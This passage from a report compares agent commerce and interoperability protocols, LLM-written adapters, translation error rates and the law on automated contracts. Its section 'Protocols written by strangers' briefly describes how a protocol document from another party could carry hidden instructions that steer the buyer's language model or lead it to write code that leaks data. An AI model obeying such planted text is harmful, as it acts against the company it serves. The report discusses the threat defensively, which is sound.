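UCP records more of what happens after payment than AP2 does. In its sample order, an "expectation" gives the promised delivery in plain words, an "event" gives the time of delivery, and an "adjustment" records a refund and the reason for it. For the 500 parts, these could hold the promised date of 12 March, the actual delivery on 18 March and the refund of €126. The rule for the refund, 1% for each day late, would still be in plain text or in a separate contract, so a person or a language model would have to work out that the refund was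 due.

OpenAI and Stripe built a competing checkout protocol, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* also lists Meta as a creator. The protocol covers product lists, carts, checkout and the transfer of payment details. The user saves a card in ChatGPT, and OpenAI sends the details to the seller's payment company with limits attached, such as a maximum amount. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* explains that the payment company then returns a single-use token, which the seller uses to take the payment. The token stops the seller from charging more than the maximum, but it is weaker evidence of what the user wanted to buy than an AP2 mandate is.

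According to the protocol's website, Agentic Commerce Protocol, a way for AI platforms to find participating sellers is still in development. UCP's standard address gives it an advantage there, but an agent still needs to know which seller's address to try.

x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created, does a narrower job. It uses the web's error code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved decades ago and hardly anyone used. If the buyer's agent requests a price list that costs one cent, the server answers with code 402, the price and where to pay. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and gets the list. This works well when the goods arrive immediately. It suits the 500 parts badly, because the money would move weeks before the parts and the buyer usually couldn't reverse the payment.

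The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their web requests so that a shop can tell a customer's agent from an unwanted bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay issues card tokens for a particular agent to use.

| Scheme | Main job | How it fits with the others |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Prove what the buyer approved | Works inside UCP, and over A2A or MCP |
| UCP | Compare capabilities, run the checkout, track the order | Competes with the Agentic Commerce Protocol; can use AP2 for proof |
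| Agentic Commerce Protocol | List products, run the checkout, pass on payment details | Competes with UCP; its token partly overlaps with AP2 |
| x402 | Pay for a single web request | Can be the payment method in an AP2 purchase |
| Visa's and Mastercard's schemes | Recognise agents and issue card tokens for them | Can supply the card payment in a purchase made over another protocol |

### Who has adopted what

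The protocols share many supporters. Stripe and Meta helped create the Agentic Commerce Protocol and are also among UCP's developers, while Visa, Mastercard and PayPal endorse UCP. In October 2026, Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart joined the software company Sierra and others in developing another standard, for how personal agents deal with businesses (PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026)). When companies can support several standards at once, joining one commits them to little and is weak evidence of which they expect to win. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a winner, because there probably won't be one.

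Actual use is harder to see. ChatGPT's Instant Checkout was the first large service to use the Agentic Commerce Protocol. According to the payments company Eco, OpenAI retired it in March 2026 after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had gone live, though a new stable version of the protocol followed in April. OpenAI had one of the world's most popular AI products, so a large platform's backing was evidently not enough to get the protocol widely used.

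People seem willing to shop through agents. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I’m an Agent*, relays Meta's report that ten million Americans downloaded its Muse agent in 40 days, that shopping was its most common use and that purchases averaged over $200. Those figures don't show how many purchases went through an open protocol. An agent can also buy things by filling in a shop's ordinary web page, without any agreement with the shop.

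The payment layer shows more signs of convergence. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that the three companies are trying to connect their schemes. EMVCo, which maintains the card industry's technical standards, has published a draft framework for agent payments that would let merchants, banks and networks see what a consumer authorised an agent to do (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). The framework overlaps with AP2's payment mandate, but AP2's examples already use an EMVCo credential, so the two may end up being used together. For decades, card networks have also had shared rules for refunds and disputes, which the newer protocols lack.

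### A scorecard of what is missing

Kang and Diponegoro (2026) asked in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* whether agents could use current protocols to make decisions as a group. They scored each protocol on six features: rules for membership, structured debate, voting, preservation of minority views, escalation to a human, and records that allow someone to reconstruct a decision. A protocol got two points for each feature its specification fully defined, one for partial support and none otherwise.

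| Protocol | Score out of 12 | What earned the points |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | 1 | Structured records of tool calls |
| A2A | 1 | Agent Cards, as a rough form of membership |
| IBM's ACP | 2 | Roles in a conversation, and messages for bargaining |
| ANP | 0 | Nothing |
| ERC-8004 | 2 | An identity registry and a permanent history, both on the Ethereum blockchain |

Kang and Diponegoro found that no protocol supported voting, preserving minority views or escalating to a human. The first two findings look right, but the third is too harsh. They gave partial credit for meeting part of a definition, and an A2A task can pause for a person's input or approval. A2A doesn't define when an agent must do this, so one point seems fair. There is a similar case for giving MCP a point, because a server can ask the user a question during a tool call, but they considered that feature and rejected it as a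 mere request for input.

The score for IBM's ACP, by contrast, is too high. It rests on a description of ACP as a descendant of FIPA's language, with message types such as "propose" and "counter". IBM's protocol used ordinary web requests and MIME messages, and *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as a web-request protocol. Without the bargaining messages, ACP loses its point for debate and probably the one for roles too. These corrections change the ranking, but the scores are still very low, so the general conclusion holds.

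It is less clear how much this matters for trade, since a buyer and a seller don't vote on a price. Voting and minority views matter more in Kang and Diponegoro's example, where five agents at one company judge whether a system design meets compliance rules. For the 500 parts, escalation and records matter most, and UCP already has a checkout status that sends the purchase back to a person.

A2A's supporters want to keep such features out of the core. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, argue that industry-specific rules belong in extensions because adding every industry's rules to A2A would make it harder to implement and slower to change. Stephens, Bu and colleagues (2025) made a similar case at Google in *A2A Extensions*. In Jones and Blount's example, a restaurant's agent looks up its stock through MCP, gets quotes from suppliers over A2A, checks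 out with UCP and proves its authority with AP2.

The argument is good, and FHIR's small core supports it. UCP also shows that it can work, because a seller can declare UCP on its Agent Card and exchange standard checkout data inside A2A messages. But somebody has to write each extension. Kang and Diponegoro note that A2A extensions could add all six of their features, but that nobody had proposed any such extension. A standard late-delivery clause doesn't yet have backers as large as the companies that wanted a standard checkout, which included several of the world's largest.

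### What Eon's agents could not pass on

Eon, a cloud data company, runs an assistant called Buzz that answers questions about a customer's systems. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* explains that about twenty of Buzz's specialist agents share one service and call each other directly. Eon put others behind A2A, partly so that customers could add agents Eon had never seen. To add one, an administrator pastes in the agent's address and login details. Buzz then reads its Agent Card and starts sending the agent suitable questions.

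A2A had no standard place to identify the user making a request. This affected the answers because Eon's customers define terms differently by team and region. If a sales manager asks how many active customers there are, the right number can depend on the manager's role, but the request identified only Buzz as the sender. Eon's engineers therefore put the user's name inside the conversation identifier, and the remote agent extracted it. This worked because Eon had written both agents. Someone else's agent wouldn't be written to look there, and A2A version 1.0 advises against such uses unless the client knows how the server will treat the identifier.

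Eon's biggest problem was provenance, meaning a record of where an answer came from. If an agent replies that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, a colleague can't check the number without knowing which data and definitions the agent used. A2A carried the answer but had no standard field for its provenance, so Eon wrote its own extension. The same problem could arise with the 500 parts. A seller's agent that promises 12 March may have read the factory schedule or guessed, and the buyer would see the same message in either case.

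Eon would choose A2A again, mainly because Agent Cards let it add agents without new code. The foundation that published this account also hosts A2A, so the complaints are more believable than the praise. Eon was still using version 0.3 in August, five months after version 1.0 came out.

### Proving who an agent is and what it did

Zou and colleagues compare more than 50 efforts related to agent identity and records, and propose their own system, InterSAGE, to run alongside A2A and MCP. It would give each agent an identity card that separately proves who wrote the agent, which code it runs, who operates it and where. An attacker who took over the operator's computers therefore could not pretend that a different developer had written the agent.

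InterSAGE would also replace an agent's own description of its skills with credentials signed by the supplier of each skill or tool. This goes further than signing an Agent Card, because the agent's owner writes the card. A credential is still evidence only of what its issuer checked. The supplier of an ordering tool can confirm that the seller's agent has the tool, but not that the seller ships on time.

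Each agent would keep a signed log in which every entry contains a hash of the one before, so anyone who changed an entry would also have to change every later one. A company that controls its own log could in principle rewrite all of it, so the other side needs its own copy of at least some entries. InterSAGE relies on the computer's operating system to protect the signing key, so the buyer has to trust the seller's computers to some extent. Zou and colleagues present a design and leave tests and detailed proofs for later work, so its costs and reliability are still unknown.

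For a simple purchase, two companies could get much of the benefit by signing one document with the agreed terms and each keeping a copy. AP2 already does this for the price and the goods.

### When two programs make a contract

American law has long allowed programs to make contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of it or reviewed the terms. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 says that a contract isn't invalid just because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Companies using EDI covered these questions in their trading partner agreements, but agents acting for strangers will often have no such agreement.

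These laws give less guidance on an agent that does something its owner didn't want. The 1999 act lets a person undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's program, such as a typing error the program gave them no chance to correct. It doesn't clearly help a company whose own agent made the mistake.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed this more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The model law attributes an automated system's actions to whomever the parties agreed on or, if they made no such agreement, to the person who uses the system. The other party can't rely on an action if the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. A model law is a template for legislation and isn't binding until a country enacts it.

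Suppose a buyer signs a mandate for 500 parts, but its agent orders 500,000 by mistake. Under the model law, the seller might not be able to enforce the order if it should have noticed that something was wrong. AP2 strengthens the buyer's case because the seller's software has to compare the order with the signed mandate.

The delivery date is different because the buyer is probably bound by it. The manager wanted the parts by 1 March, but the agent accepted the seller's proposal of 12 March, and the seller saw nothing in the mandate against that date. PayPal describes AP2 as placing accountability on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, not on the agent. Any complaint the manager has about the date is therefore with the company that supplied the agent, and its success will depend on that company's terms of service.

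## 2024 to 2026: Language models write the adapters

Adapters used to be expensive because people wrote them. Walker and colleagues assumed in 2005 that one hospital interface would cost $50,000, and suppliers to large retailers kept a separate X12 map for each important customer. A language model can now read an unfamiliar format and write a translator for it, sometimes for a few cents. This is the main reason the history of EDI and HL7 may be a poor guide to AI agents, which might not need a common standard if adapters are nearly free.

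### Agora lets agents write their own protocols

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) presents Agora, a system designed around a trade-off between plain language and fixed message formats. Plain language can deal with any subject and needs no programming, but every message requires a call to a language model and may be ambiguous. A fixed format is precise and takes little computation, but programmers have to build it and it covers only one subject. Agora's agents use plain language for rare exchanges and write their own fixed formats for frequent ones.

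Suppose the buyer and seller of the AB-500 parts used it:

1. The buyer's agent sends its first few orders in plain English, and a language model at each end reads and writes the messages.
2. After several orders, the buyer's agent looks for an existing protocol that would do the job. If it finds none, it proposes one.
3. The two agents negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of the messages. It might specify that quantities count pieces and that prices exclude tax.
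4. Each agent can have its language model write a program that handles these messages.
5. From then on, the programs exchange orders without calling a language model. If one of them fails, the agents go back to plain English.

A later order would look roughly like this:

```
{
  "protocolHash": "<hash of the parts-order document>",
  "protocolSources": ["https://seller.example/parts-order.txt"],
  "body": "{ 'part': 'AB-500', 'pieces': 500,
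             'eur_each_before_tax': 4.00, 'deliver_by': '2027-03-01' }"
}
```

The hash serves as the protocol's name, so no central body has to assign one. A seller that doesn't have the document downloads it from the listed address and checks that the hash matches. Other buyers can reuse the document, and the text of an existing standard can also serve as a protocol document. ebXML was also meant to derive agreements automatically, but only by choosing among options that people had already defined.

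Marro and colleagues first tried Agora on two agents, one booking guided tours in London and the other supplying weather forecasts. A forecast in plain language cost 2.0 cents on average. Negotiating a protocol and writing the programs to use it cost 4.3 cents, so the protocol paid for itself by the third forecast.

They then built a network of 100 agents, in which 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 services such as taxis, hotels and restaurants. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. An assistant looked for an existing protocol after three exchanges of the same kind with a service, and negotiated a new one after five. The run cost $7.67, compared with $36.23 when the agents used only plain language. Negotiation accounted for 6% of the $7.67. Checking whether an existing protocol was suitable, a task similar to reading each retailer's EDI guide, accounted for 22%.

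The test used 2024 models and prices, and it was easy. Every request took a single round, the team told the agents where to find each other, and some of the tools, such as the taxi service, were simulated. The cost figures also don't show how many answers were right, and saving three cents doesn't matter on a €2,100 order. The more useful result for the buyer is that agents running on different models could agree in writing on what the numbers meant.

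### Comparing protocols and bridging them

Agora did less well in *ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025), a later comparison that ran the same agents, with the same model and prompts, over four protocols.

| | A2A | IBM's ACP | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success score on questions about documents | 9.29 | 5.25 | 7.28 | 6.27 |
| Average time per request in a queue of 1,000 | 9.70 s | 9.66 s | 11.36 s | 13.14 s |
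| Share of answer-finding ability kept after agents crashed | 99% | 92% | 87% | 81% |
| Security features supported, out of five | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The first row is puzzling because a message format shouldn't nearly double the success of otherwise identical agents. Some of the difference may come from the software that connected the agents to each protocol, or from chance. The timings are easier to believe. The benchmark leaves out the cost of model calls, which Agora was meant to reduce.

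No protocol was best in every comparison, so Du and colleagues built a router that picks one for each link between agents. They tested it on 60 written scenarios, each with one correct protocol per link. Given performance data, the router got every link right in 38 of the 60 scenarios, but in only three of the twelve hardest. When it chose well, it helped a little. In the test with crashing agents, recovery took 6.55 seconds, down from 8.00.

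If two agents use different protocols, a bridge between them moves the contents of each field into the other protocol's format. In a test on one machine, this took about 0.8 milliseconds per message, which is negligible compared with the seconds a language model needs. But the bridge doesn't automatically preserve security protections, such as ANP's end-to-end encryption, when a message moves to an A2A link. Kille's mail gateway had the same problem with X.400's proof of delivery.

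Companies already offer such products. Zou and colleagues describe IBM's ContextForge, a gateway that passes on MCP, A2A and ordinary web requests, and Microsoft's AgentMesh, which translates between A2A, MCP and a third protocol. AgentMesh also gives programs an identity and checks their actions against a set of rules. That could be enough inside one company, but an outside seller has no particular reason to trust an identity that the buyer's own gateway issued.

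### How accurate are the translations?

Most published tests of translation by language models concern health data. *Enabling interoperability across disparate health data sources using Large Language Models* (Ozonze, Okonor and colleagues, 2026) and *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data* (Riquelme-Tornel, Costa del Amo and Martínez-Costa, 2026) test matching database fields to FHIR. *ConStruM* (2026) tests matching to OMOP, a common layout for medical research databases. *SAGAI-MID* (2026) covers a more general task, in which models translate between mismatched interfaces while the systems are running.

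| Test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ozonze and colleagues: four research data models to FHIR | ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek in early 2025 | 314 of 2,583 matches wrong, or 12% |
| Riquelme-Tornel and colleagues: 65 hospital fields to FHIR | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | 81% and 70% right |
| *ConStruM*: 155 matching decisions for OMOP | GPT-4.1 | 62% right |
| *SAGAI-MID*: ten mismatched interfaces | Several, including GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 | 73% to 90% right at the first attempt |

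The second result slightly overstates how well the models did, because a model could suggest several FHIR fields for each hospital field and needed only one to be right. When Riquelme-Tornel and colleagues removed the descriptions of the hospital's tables, GPT-4o's score fell to between 73% and 77%.

The mistakes were mostly near misses. For example, one model matched the date of a medical procedure to the end of the period in which it took place. The answers also changed from one run to the next. In one of the tasks set by Ozonze and colleagues, ChatGPT was much less consistent than DeepSeek. It found the right match at least once in three runs for 90% of the fields, but all three times for only 23%.

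*SAGAI-MID* reports the oddest result. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, failed every attempt at a simple unit conversion (such as boxes to pieces) that other models always got right, although they did better on complicated translations.

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o came out in 2024, so error rates today are probably lower. An order for machine parts is also simpler than a medical record. People make mistakes too. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model filled in forms from doctors' notes in 16 seconds per note and agreed with the hospital's routine data 84% of the time. A manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine data was wrong.

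Software can catch some of the errors. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026) describes a system for translating between car makers' engineering models, in which a checking program returns error messages to the language model until the result is valid. But valid output can still be wrong. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) uses a similar repair step to turn clinical notes into FHIR, and reports 42 errors remaining across 20 notes. Only three broke FHIR's format. The other 39, such as missed conditions and wrong codes, were in records that a format check would accept. The sample is very small, and a simpler program may have replaced the language model in some runs, but D'Amore's team found much the same in documents from certified record systems in 2014.

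### Forty fields and three translators

A small error rate per field becomes a large one per order. Suppose an order has 40 fields and passes through three translators, at the buyer, a marketplace and the seller. If each translator gets 1% of fields wrong, a given translator has a 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, chance of getting the whole order right. The chance that all three do is 0.99¹²⁰, or 30%.

| Errors per field | Orders intact after one translator | Orders intact after three |
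|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.6% | Almost none |
| 1% | 67% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 89% |
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

For 99% of orders to arrive intact, each translator could get only about one field in 12,000 wrong.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In practice they cluster in the difficult fields, so more orders would arrive intact than the table suggests, and many of the 40 fields won't matter much anyway. (Nobody will lose money over a misspelt contact name.)

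It matters more whether the model translates each order itself or writes a program once to do it. A model that translates each order itself makes scattered mistakes, so one order in a hundred might have the wrong quantity, and no test on last week's orders will reveal which. A program repeats its mistakes, so if it confuses boxes with pieces, a trial on twenty old orders should expose the fault, which then needs fixing only once. This is a better reason than cost for Agora's agents to write programs, provided somebody tests them.

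### Can a platform keep agents out?

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2025) argues that language models will break closed platforms' hold on their users by making it easy to write adapters for any interface built for programs. If a platform doesn't offer such an interface, an agent can use the website as a person would, by reading the page and clicking buttons. The paper concludes that platforms can no longer keep competitors out by closing their interfaces, and that users can leave without losing their data or contacts.

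The second step depends on how well agents use websites. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic test sites, the best score rose from 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%. So lack of ability is unlikely to be the obstacle for long. But real sites may try to keep agents out, which the test sites didn't do. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, sends suspected AI crawlers into a maze of meaningless pages.

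Marro and Torr answer several objections. One is that laws forcing platforms to open would be better. They reply that such laws are slow and that agents can help in the meantime. Another is that shared vocabularies are more trustworthy than improvised translation. Marro and Torr say agents should use those vocabularies where they exist and let models fill the gaps.

Platforms have to pay for the traffic agents cause and may lose advertising income, so Marro and Torr accept that agents should respect a platform's fees, usage limits and contracts. They seem to overlook that a platform could use its fees and limits to keep most agents out, which would bring back the barriers between platforms. They also concede that lock-in could move from platforms to agents. If most buyers used one company's agent, sellers would have to suit that company, much as suppliers had to suit Walmart.

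Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is the first big test of whether a platform can refuse access to a customer's AI agent. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon through the customer's own account. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it would not authorise this. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

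Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop because the judge thought it probably needed Amazon's permission, even with the customer's consent (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court put that order on hold within days and threw it out on 4 August. It reasoned that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help (summarised in EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*).

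Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left its decision in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The case returns to the district court, and Comet can keep shopping on Amazon for now. Retail Insight Network notes that the ruling covers only the facts then before the court and sets no general rule for agents. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to make its site easy for agents to use.

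Amazon helps develop the Universal Commerce Protocol, so it doesn't oppose all agents. It seems to want to set the terms of their access, as the economic models would predict for a firm with a large network. The case also reveals a problem for every identity scheme in the previous section, because an agent that identifies itself is easier to refuse. American hospitals and record vendors face penalties for refusing to share data without good reason, but shops have no such duty towards agents. An agent's owner will want something in return for identifying it, such as better prices or a way to dispute a charge.

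### Protocols written by strangers

Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* that Agora assumes the agents are cooperating and doesn't define what an attacker might do. This assumption is risky because a protocol document is text from a stranger that the buyer's language model reads and turns into a program on the buyer's own computers. Like an Agent Card, the document could contain hidden instructions. It could also lead the model to write a program that reveals more than it should.

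The hash doesn't help much here, because a harmful document also has a valid hash. Agora also uses SHA-1, an old hash function. Since 2017 researchers have been able to make two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest seller could in principle show the buyer one version and later produce another.

A document can also be safe for the computer and bad for the company. Suppose its terms bind the buyer to any new price unless the buyer objects within an hour. An agent that checks only whether it can carry out the protocol might agree to those terms.

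Marro and Torr propose three layers of protection for agents in general. A signed document sets out what an agent may do, a program checks each action against that document before the agent takes it, and a third layer can stop the agent or reverse what it did. The checking program is the hard part, because it has to be fast and can't keep interrupting the user. Generated programs should also run in isolation, with access only to the data they need.

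### What adapters can't translate

Cheap adapters weaken the old argument for a common format, whose main saving is now in checking the adapters. Joining 100 companies in pairs takes 4,950 adapters, which would cost about $213 at Agora's 4.3 cents each. Checking them at one hour each would take 4,950 hours, compared with 100 hours if each company translates only to and from a common format.

A good standard also makes translation easier. *Infherno* (2025) presents an agent that converts clinical notes to FHIR by looking up terms in a shared medical vocabulary and correcting its output when FHIR software reports an error. Without the vocabulary and the software, the agent would have less to check its work against. Companies that already trade with each other may still decide they can do without a common format, since they can test an adapter on years of old orders that companies trading for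 the first time don't have.

Translation doesn't settle identity, authorisation or commitments. A model can translate the seller's "accepted" into any format, but it can't give the seller's agent the authority to accept or make the seller pay for a late delivery. Adapters can also invalidate digital signatures. If an adapter changes even the date format in the purchasing manager's mandate, the signature no longer matches. The adapter could sign the new version itself, but then the seller would have to trust the adapter instead of the manager.

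The common core therefore changes in content more than in size. The companies can leave the product descriptions, questions and most of the bargaining to a translator, but the mandate and final terms must arrive exactly as their signers wrote them, in a format that both companies' software can already read.
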